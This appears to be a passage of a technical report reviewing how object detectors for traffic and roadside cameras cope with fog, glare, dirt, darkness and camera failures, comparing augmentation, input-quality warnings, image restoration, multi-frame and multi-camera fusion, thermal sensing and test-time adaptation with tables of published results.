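Mintun and colleagues then built ten new corruptions that were as unlike those of ImageNet-C as possible, and no harder for a standard network. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation took off the error:

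| Augmentation | Original corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of the image, lost nearly all its benefit on the new corruptions because most of them did not resemble noise. AugMix, which uses a wider range of changes, kept more than half of its benefit. Mintun and colleagues give glare as an example of an important corruption that a model might fail on despite doing well in standard tests.

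The camera-failure results fit this account. For 12 of the 13 failures, training on images with the same failure gave the largest gain. The exception was condensation, for which training on broken-lens images helped most.

### RESBev and disturbances left out of training

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer, although its method changes the model as well as the training images. The method is an add-on for detectors that build a bird's-eye-view map from a car's cameras. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction with details from the current, possibly degraded images. During training, it learns to reproduce the map that clean images would give.

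Training used five disturbances: fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack that alter pixels slightly to mislead the model. The test added five others: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third attack. The table gives the IoU for vehicle areas on nuScenes, in per cent, before and after adding RESBev:

| Model | Clean images | Disturbances used in training | Disturbances left out |
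|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 → 33.3 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 → 55.9 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 → 43.1 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 → 47.0 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

RESBev did about as well on the disturbances left out of training as on the others. In 3D detection, it raised BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score on the left-out disturbances from 27.9 to 50.8, close to the 51.8 that BEVFormer scores on clean images without RESBev.

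This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because several of the new disturbances resemble the old ones. Darkness and excess brightness both multiply every pixel by a constant. Failed cameras and lost frames both remove some of the six current views. The third attack works on the same principle as the other two. Of the new disturbances, noise is the most clearly different from the old ones.

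The detailed scores also suggest that RESBev makes little use of the degraded images. SimpleBEV with RESBev scored between 33.6 and 33.9 under every natural disturbance at every severity level. It scored no higher when the images were 15% darker than when four of the six cameras were black. A model that used the current images properly should do much better with the darker images. RESBev probably relies mostly on its prediction from the previous frame, which would explain why the type of disturbance hardly affects the score.

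Some scores without RESBev are surprisingly low. Darkening the images by 15% cut SimpleBEV's IoU from 55.7 to 21.0, even though that removes almost no detail. If the original models were unusually fragile, the published gains are inflated. Zhuo and colleagues also don't report scores for the original models retrained on the same five disturbances, so readers can't separate the effect of RESBev from that of the training images.

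A roadside camera does not move, which should make the next map easier to predict, but mud can cover the same lane for months and leave no recent clean view to predict from. In the longest test, LSS with RESBev lost at most about 2% of its score over 50 degraded frames in a row. That is weak evidence of how it would perform with a permanent blind spot.

### Comparisons on traffic detectors

Two papers compare common augmentations on the same detector, a Faster R-CNN trained on clean Cityscapes street scenes and tested on the 15 standard corruptions. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PhysAug*, published most of the scores, and *Boosting Single-domain Generalized Object Detection via Vision-Language Knowledge Interaction* (2025) repeated them and added a method of its own. The scores are mAP:

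| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Brightness | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.2 | 15.4 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| Cutout | 42.5 | 15.7 | 32.3 | 18.9 |
| PhotoDistort | 42.7 | 16.9 | 39.1 | 18.7 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 18.1 | 33.7 | 19.3 |
| StylizedAug | 36.3 | 17.2 | 31.9 | 18.5 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 20.8 | 38.7 | 21.9 |
| PhysAug | 42.6 | 22.6 | 39.5 | 25.5 |
| Method from the 2025 paper | 42.2 | 24.2 | 40.0 | 25.3 |

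Cutout had almost no effect. PhotoDistort, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour, raised the brightness score by 7.1 points but the motion-blur score by only 0.4, which is consistent with augmentations helping most against corruptions that resemble them. AugMix and StylizedAug improved scores on corrupted images but lowered scores on clean images by 2.7 and 5.9 points respectively. If a roadside camera gives clear images most of the time, a detector trained this way could find fewer vehicles overall.

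PhysAug adds uneven lighting and random wave patterns to training images to imitate particles in the air. It retained 53% of its clean-image score, compared with 36% for the baseline. The 2025 method retained 57%, but it also uses a vision-language model during training, so its result does not measure the effect of augmentation alone.

Xu and colleagues also tested PhysAug on real driving images. They trained detectors on sunny daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions:

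| Condition | Baseline mAP | PhysAug mAP | Retained, baseline | Retained, PhysAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 50.4 | 60.2 | – | – |
| Clear night | 37.5 | 44.9 | 74% | 75% |
| Rain at dusk | 29.2 | 41.2 | 58% | 68% |
| Rain at night | 14.6 | 23.1 | 29% | 38% |
| Fog by day | 33.1 | 40.8 | 66% | 68% |

PhysAug scored higher in every condition, but it also gained 9.8 points on sunny images. On clear nights and in fog, the detector retained almost the same share of its sunny score as before, so most of the gain there came from a better detector in general. Only in rain did it become clearly more robust. (The published average for the baseline in the four difficult conditions is 30.2, but the individual scores average 28.6.)

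Training on the exact degradation used in the test gives larger gains. In *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, a detector trained on clear images lost 19% to 61% of its mAP@50 in fog. Separate detectors trained on each fog density recovered nearly all of this loss. The one trained on moderate fog scored higher in that fog than the clear-image detector did on clear images. The labels stop at 100 m, about the limit of visibility in moderate fog, so the fog hid distracting background but no labelled vehicles. Fog at a real roadside camera varies, and the camera may need to detect vehicles beyond 100 m.

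Using a single model for clear and foggy weather usually involves a compromise. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, found that mixed training let the detector work in thicker fog but reduced its performance under clear skies by 9.1%. The detector still failed beyond a certain fog density. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) trained three YOLO11 detectors with different shares of foggy images. The largest improvement came from including any fog at all, which agrees with the earlier finding that a small share of similar images can be enough.

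The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the training set. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), the augmentation method AugMix raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but lowered it by 0.15 points on the much larger ImageNet. Training on stylised images lowered it by 26 points on CIFAR-100 and 15 points on ImageNet. These tests used image classification, so an agency would have to measure the effect on its own detector.

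### How to test an augmentation fairly

Every model in a comparison should have the same number of training steps. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on uniform noise improved when they doubled its training from 100 to 200 passes on the same kind of images. Adding images to the training set can also lengthen training. In *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026), pasting extra children into daycare images increased the training set from 2,289 to 3,446 images. With the same number of passes, a model trained on the larger set would take 1.5 times as many steps.

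*Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) trained each vehicle detector five times on drone images with random blur and noise. On average, the baseline retained 92.0% of its score on clean images and the proposed design retained 97.1%, with a spread of at most 0.4 points between runs. The gap is far too large to be variation between runs, and it can't come from the augmentation, because both detectors used it.

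The test corruptions should also differ in kind from those in training. Mintun and colleagues recommend using separate groups of corruptions for development and final testing, as researchers already do with images. A developer could use blur and noise to choose the settings, then test once on glare and mud. Training on Gaussian blur and testing on motion blur would be a much weaker check.

Models still need to be tested on real degraded images, because gains on simulated corruptions, even ones left out of training, may not carry over to real conditions, as in the drone tests at night. A road agency could label frames from its own cameras at night, in low sun and just before lens cleaning, keep them out of training and test the model on each group separately.

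Such a test can be small if both models process the same frames. Suppose the frames show 400 vehicles, and the augmented model finds 40 that the ordinary one misses but misses 20 that the ordinary one finds, so its recall is 5 percentage points higher. If the models were equally good, the 60 disagreements should split about 30 to 30, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance only about once in 100 tests. This calculation assumes the vehicles are independent, so the agency should choose frames from many days and cameras instead of one long recording.

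## Measures taken while the camera is running

Training prepares a model for degraded images before anyone installs it. Once the camera is running, its operator can also reject bad images, restore them with software, combine several frames or sensors, or let the model adapt to the site:

| Measure | Input | Output | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting bad input | One image | A warning score | False alarms | Misses light dirt and moderate darkening |
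| Restoring the image | One degraded image | A cleaner-looking image | Computing time | Removes or invents detail |
| Using several frames | Successive images of one object | One combined answer | A short delay | The same fault spoils every frame |
| Using several cameras or sensors | Simultaneous views | One set of detections | Hardware and calibration | No view shows the object, or one is misaligned |
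| Adapting on site | Unlabelled images | An altered model | Computing time and supervision | The model learns from its own errors |

### Detecting bad input

A detector's confidence is a poor warning of degraded images because it covers only the objects the detector reports. Suppose a detector finds three nearby cars with scores of 0.9 and seven distant ones with scores of 0.5 in a clear frame. If fog then hides the distant cars, the average score rises from 0.62 to 0.9, although the detector now misses most of the traffic.

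Becker and colleagues instead measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. They call the arrangement of these features a degradation manifold. A small extra network runs alongside the detector, and they train it as follows:

1. Software degrades two different photographs with the same random sequence of operations, such as blur followed by compression.
2. The network condenses each photograph's features into a short list of numbers. Training pulls the two lists together and pushes them away from the lists of images with other degradations. The photographs show different things, so the degradation is what they have in common.
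3. The software also cuts out the middle of each degraded image and enlarges it, which loses resolution. Training pushes these enlarged images away from the originals, so that the network picks up small losses of detail.
4. The average list for clean images becomes the reference point.

The warning score for a new image is then

score = 1 − z · μ

Here z is the image's list and μ is the reference point, both scaled to a length of 1. The score is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Operators set the warning threshold on clean images, for example so that 95% of them pass.

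The table compares this score with other warning signals on COCO photographs with mixed corruptions. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random degraded image gets a higher warning score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%:

| Warning signal | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 85.4% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
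| ARNIQA, an image-quality network | 73.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Detector confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.9% | 61.5% | 77.7% |

The simple classifier comes fairly close to the manifold method, so simply training on degraded images provides much of the benefit. At severity 1, confidence is barely better than guessing. With a threshold that lets 95% of clean images pass, the manifold method misses 26% of degraded images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5, while confidence misses 90% at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5.

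Two weaknesses that matter for roadside cameras don't show in the averages. On spatter, which imitates splashes on the lens, the method scored only 55% at severity 1 and 61% at severity 2, but 87% at severity 3. On darkening, it stayed close to 50% at the first four of five severity levels. The method would therefore be a poor check for light dirt or a gradual loss of brightness.

The method scored 94.7% at severity 1 and 99.8% at severity 5 on DETRAC, a set of traffic videos filmed from above the road. It scored lower on driving images taken in real weather, with 77.4% in dense fog and 68.9% in heavy snow. Adding artificial weather to its training raised these scores to 81.5% and 71.9%.

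A high score is also not a measure of how many vehicles the detector will miss. Becker and colleagues compared AUROC with the loss of mAP for 120 combinations of degradation and severity, and found a rank correlation of 0.85 but a linear correlation of only 0.41. Degradations that are easier to recognise usually lower mAP more, but not in proportion.

The check adds 0.67 milliseconds to a detector that takes 4.87 milliseconds per image. Its main drawback in operation is false alarms. If 5% of clean images trigger a warning and the system checks one image a minute, each camera produces about 72 false alarms a day. The 936 New York cameras described earlier would together produce more than 67,000 a day. Requiring several warnings in a row would remove only some of them, as with the obstruction alarms in New York State.

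Becker and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to a warning by taking another image, preprocessing the image or switching to another model, but they don't test these responses. For a road agency, the right response depends on how long the warning lasts and what the system does with its output:

- **Abstain:** A traffic counter should record a bad period as missing, not as an empty road. If a camera counts 540 cars in 54 usable minutes, the agency can estimate 600 for the hour. Treating the other six minutes as empty would understate traffic by a tenth.
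- **Call for cleaning:** A warning that persists in dry daylight suggests dirt or a camera fault. A soiling detector can then show which part of the view is affected. A warning at the same time every evening more likely comes from the sun.
- **Ask a person:** This is affordable for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as a stolen-vehicle alert, but not for every doubtful frame in a traffic count.

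### Restoring the image before detection

Restoration software tries to remove the degradation and passes the result to an unchanged detector. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed such a method for glare. They first measured how a camera spreads light by photographing a lamp through a 2 mm hole at several exposures. They described the spread with this function:

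g(r) = p₁ · δ(r) + p₂ · exp(−p₃ · r^p₄)

r is the distance from the bright point in pixels. The first term is the light that lands in the right place, and the second is the glow around it. The four p values come from fitting the function to the photographs. A calculation called deconvolution can then reverse the spread, but it needs the lamp's true brightness, which a saturated image doesn't contain.

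Alam and colleagues estimated a headlight's true brightness from pixels that should be almost black. Suppose 0.01% of the headlight's light spreads to one of these pixels. If that pixel has a value of 2, the headlight's true value is about 20,000, although the camera stored it as 255. They replaced the saturated values with the estimated brightness and then deconvolved the image.

On selected night images from a car, the object detector reported 15 objects before treatment and 17 after it. Four of the seven other methods tested, including a dehazing network and two ways of sharpening the image, reduced the number to 13 or 14. These counts are weak evidence because they include false detections. Depending on the method, the detector reported one to three buses in the same images.

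The method needs enough dark pixels and works best when the light source is in the picture. It would suit a fixed camera in one respect, because engineers could measure the spread of light once for each camera. But dirt building up on the window would change the spread and make the correction less accurate.

Newer studies show larger gains and explain some of the failures. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), a study of aerial images, a YOLO11 detector trained only on clean images recovered 75.7% of its lost mAP@50 when software first restored the artificially degraded images. If the score had fallen from 0.80 to 0.40, this would bring it back to about 0.70. Restoration also helped on real degraded images, but the share recovered could not be calculated without clean copies.

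Filling in missing areas is less useful. *REVIVE* (2026), a paper on vandalised vehicle cameras, tested two classical methods that fill a damaged area from the pixels around it. Both made the pictures more similar to the originals but improved detection recall only modestly. The filled area can look like a convincing patch of road even if the original picture had a car there.

*TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) measured how often restoring a degraded image harms detection. It applied four types of degradation at three strengths to 200 COCO photographs, then restored each image with a network trained for that type. Of the 2,400 restorations, 21.1% increased the detector's loss. In 18.1%, the detector missed more objects or its F1 score fell. After one restoration that made the picture look cleaner, the detector changed a correct "cow" to "horse" and became more confident. After another, it reported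 a car where there was none.

Pham's system, TaskGuard, decides whether to use each restored image. It estimates the benefit from the change in every pixel and the effect of that change on the detector's loss:

estimated benefit = −Σ (slope of the loss × change in the pixel)

If brightening a pixel by one step would raise the loss by 0.02, and restoration brightens it by five steps, that pixel contributes −0.10. TaskGuard adds up these contributions within each of 64 regions and combines the totals with other measurements, such as changes in confidence. It uses the restored image only if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold.

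The table compares restoring every image with letting TaskGuard choose. A harmful restoration is one that increases the detector's loss:

| Degradation | Harmful, restoring all | Harmful, TaskGuard | AP, restoring all | AP, TaskGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 19.5% | 11.0% | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Motion blur | 7.8% | 4.8% | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Rain | 32.5% | 7.7% | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Poor focus | 24.7% | 12.8% | 48.6 | 48.3 |

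Restoring every image gave the highest AP for every degradation, because the gains outweighed the losses. That may be the better choice for traffic counts, where errors partly average out. For alerts, avoiding new errors in individual images may matter more.

TaskGuard doesn't save computing time, because it can decide only after the restoration network has run. It then needs the detector's output for both the original and restored images, as well as the slope of the loss. True labels aren't available during operation, so it calculates the slope using the boxes that the detector finds in the restored image. If restoration creates a false car and the detector finds it, that box is included in the calculation. For individual regions, Pham found a correlation of only 0.26 between this estimate and the actual benefit. The complete system ranked whole images better, with a rank correlation of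 0.62 on types of degradation it had not been trained on.

On 198 photographs of real rain, restoring every image raised average precision (AP) from 35.8 to 38.2. TaskGuard used only eight of the restored images and reached 37.7, so those eight accounted for most of the gain.

Another option is to train the restoration network and the detector together, so that the restoration network learns to produce images the detector can use. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) compared several ways of training them jointly, and its own method improved mAP by 2.0 to 2.9 points on real images of haze and darkness. Restoration can still add false detail, as plate super-resolution did.

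### Using several frames

A passing headlight or a dropped frame spoils only part of a video. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of being spoiled, a majority vote over three frames fails only when at least two are bad, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If dirt spoils the same view for hours, all three frames are bad and the vote doesn't help.

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested a more flexible form of voting on the three sets of traffic signs they later used for augmentation. A sliding window holds three images of the same sign. One or more neural networks estimate the probability of each sign category in every image, and a second model uses all the probabilities to make the final decision. With one network and the eight categories of the German set, the second model receives 24 probabilities.

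On clean images, the sliding window reached 100% on all three sets. The team then added the 13 camera failures used in the later study, without training the models on them. On the German signs, the sliding window still reached 100% with blur, condensation, dirt, dead pixels and two faults in the camera's image processing. On the Italian and Belgian signs, it did so for hardly any of the failures.

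The researchers applied the same failure to every frame in a window, so this test involved lasting faults. The perfect score with dirt seems to contradict the argument about voting. A likely explanation is that the sign grows larger as the car approaches, which makes some of the three images easier to read through the same dirt. The window helped little with broken lenses, ice, strong noise, or extreme darkness or brightness, which can spoil all three images.

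The Belgian set differs from the other two because different cameras took its three images at the same moment, so its results are evidence for combining viewpoints but not for waiting for another frame.

A fixed roadside camera also gets new information if the vehicle moves. In the earlier example, a splash of mud hid a strip of road 6.7 m wide. A car travelling at 50 km/h crosses that strip in about half a second, or 12 frames at 25 frames per second. Three consecutive frames could therefore all miss the car, but a tracker that detected it beforehand can usually find it again on the other side. More frames won't reveal a car that stops behind the mud, or show whether a vehicle has crossed a stop line that the mud covers.

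The method needs little extra computing if the system stores the probabilities from earlier frames, because it then processes only the newest one. At 25 frames per second, the first and third frames are 0.08 seconds apart. That delay is negligible for counting, but a longer window could make a collision warning arrive late.

### Using several cameras

A second camera can see past dirt on the first one, and often past the truck in front of it as well. MIC-BEV, the multi-camera detector from the section on occlusion, combines the views on a bird's-eye-view map. For each cell of the map, it calculates how much weight to give each camera that covers it:

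wₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σ exp(sₘ)

Here sₙ is camera n's score for that cell, and the sum covers all the cameras that see it. A small network calculates the score from a summary of the camera's image, the cell's current features, and eight geometric values, such as the camera's height, its distance from the cell and the direction it faces. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If blur lowers the first camera's score to 1, the weights become 42%, 42% and 16%.

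Zhang and colleagues built a simulated dataset called M2I to test it. M2I covers 41 locations in CARLA, with one to four roadside cameras at each. In one test, they blurred or blacked out a randomly chosen camera:

| Detector | Clear mAP | mAP with one bad view | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 0.596 | 0.415 | 70% |
| BEVFormer | 0.637 | 0.513 | 81% |
| DETR3D | 0.701 | 0.540 | 77% |
| UVTR | 0.698 | 0.558 | 80% |
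| MIC-BEV | 0.793 | 0.734 | 93% |

The comparison favours MIC-BEV because its training also included blurred and blacked-out views. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects by adding one component at a time:

| Version | Clear mAP | mAP with one bad view | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 0.637 | 0.513 | 81% |
| + blurred and blacked-out views in training | 0.651 | 0.624 | 96% |
| + labelling of the road map | 0.717 | 0.669 | 93% |
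| + learned weighting | 0.793 | 0.734 | 93% |

Training with bad views accounts for all of the increase in the share of its score that the detector keeps when a view is bad. The learned weighting raised the score by 0.076 with clear views and 0.065 with one bad view, so it improved the detector in general but did not increase that share. The basic network has exactly the same scores as BEVFormer, which suggests that the competing detectors were trained without bad views. They might close much of the gap with the same training.

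The weights change surprisingly little when an image is bad. In scenes with four cameras, the average weight of the affected camera fell by 6.3% under mild blur, 14.2% under severe blur and 20.8% when the picture was completely black. A weight of 0.40 would therefore fall only to about 0.32 for a camera that shows nothing. Geometry affects the weights much more, and cameras with a vehicle well inside the picture get higher weights than those with it at the edge.

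Giving some camera views more weight than others can also cause errors. In one M2I scene, MIC-BEV missed a pedestrian who was tiny in a distant view and near the edge of a closer one. It gave more weight to the distant view, although the closer one showed the person more clearly. If a camera is known to have failed, it may be better to leave it out. MIC-BEV can exclude missing cameras, so a detector that flags bad input could trigger this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

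A misaligned camera can degrade detection more than a dead one because it puts distant vehicles in the wrong place instead of supplying no evidence. In tests that added faults to real images from RoScenes, the Chengdu expressway dataset, a version of the nuScenes detection score fell from 0.749 to 0.717 when one camera was blacked out. It fell to 0.699 when one camera's extrinsics were instead wrong by at most 1° and 10 cm. Multi-camera systems therefore still need the pose corrections described earlier.

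Extra cameras also slow the detector. On a data-centre graphics card, MIC-BEV processed 15.1 frames per second with one camera and 8.8 with four. The extra cameras raised its mAP on M2I from 0.451 to 0.793, though much of that increase comes from covering more of the junction.

### Adding a thermal camera

Two ordinary cameras can both fail in darkness, but thermal cameras record the heat that people and vehicles give off, so they don't need street lighting, and headlight glare affects them much less. Zhuang (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Machine Learning Methods for Challenging Traffic Video Sensing Applications*, combined an ordinary and an infrared camera to detect pedestrians by day and night. The system adjusts how much weight it gives each camera according to the light and the temperature.

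People stand out less in a thermal image when the road is about as warm as they are. Thermal cameras also can't normally read number plates, because the characters and the background have nearly the same temperature. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera housing needs a window made of a special material. Mud on the window also blocks the radiation. Engineers must align the thermal and visible-light images, or a person's heat will appear beside their visible outline.

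### Adapting the model on site without labels

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself while it is in use. A well-known method is Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021. Many networks rescale the values inside them using averages from the training images. Tent replaces these with averages from the current images, then adjusts a small set of scaling weights to make the predictions more certain:

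θ ← θ − η · ∇H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

θ stands for the scaling weights, η is the step size and pᵢ is the probability of class i. H is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are similar and zero when one class has all of it. ∇H shows how H changes with each weight. A prediction of 60% car and 40% truck has an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% gives 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore pushes the 60% upwards. If the vehicle is actually a truck, the same step makes the model more certain of a wrong answer.

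Such errors can build up when conditions keep changing. Qin Wang, Olga Fink and colleagues tested this in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) by applying 15 corruptions one after another to small photographs, without resetting the model:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.4% |
| New averages only | 35.4% |
| Tent | 60.9% |
| CoTTA | 32.5% |

Tent's error rose from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the last. Updating the averages without changing any weights was much safer. CoTTA, the method introduced in that paper, changes the weights but limits the damage by learning from the predictions of a slowly changing copy of the model and by repeatedly resetting a small random share of the weights to their original values.

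These tests used image classification. Detection on a roadside camera brings further risks. A detector that misses every dark car at night may have high confidence that the road is empty, so raising its confidence would reinforce the error. Successive frames from a fixed camera are also nearly identical, so the new averages may reflect only one background or one traffic jam.

An agency trying adaptation could keep the original model and regularly compare both versions on labelled frames from the site, as in the test described for augmentation. If the adapted model does worse, staff can restore the original weights. This still requires some labelling, but without it staff could mistake an increase in the model's confidence for an improvement in accuracy.
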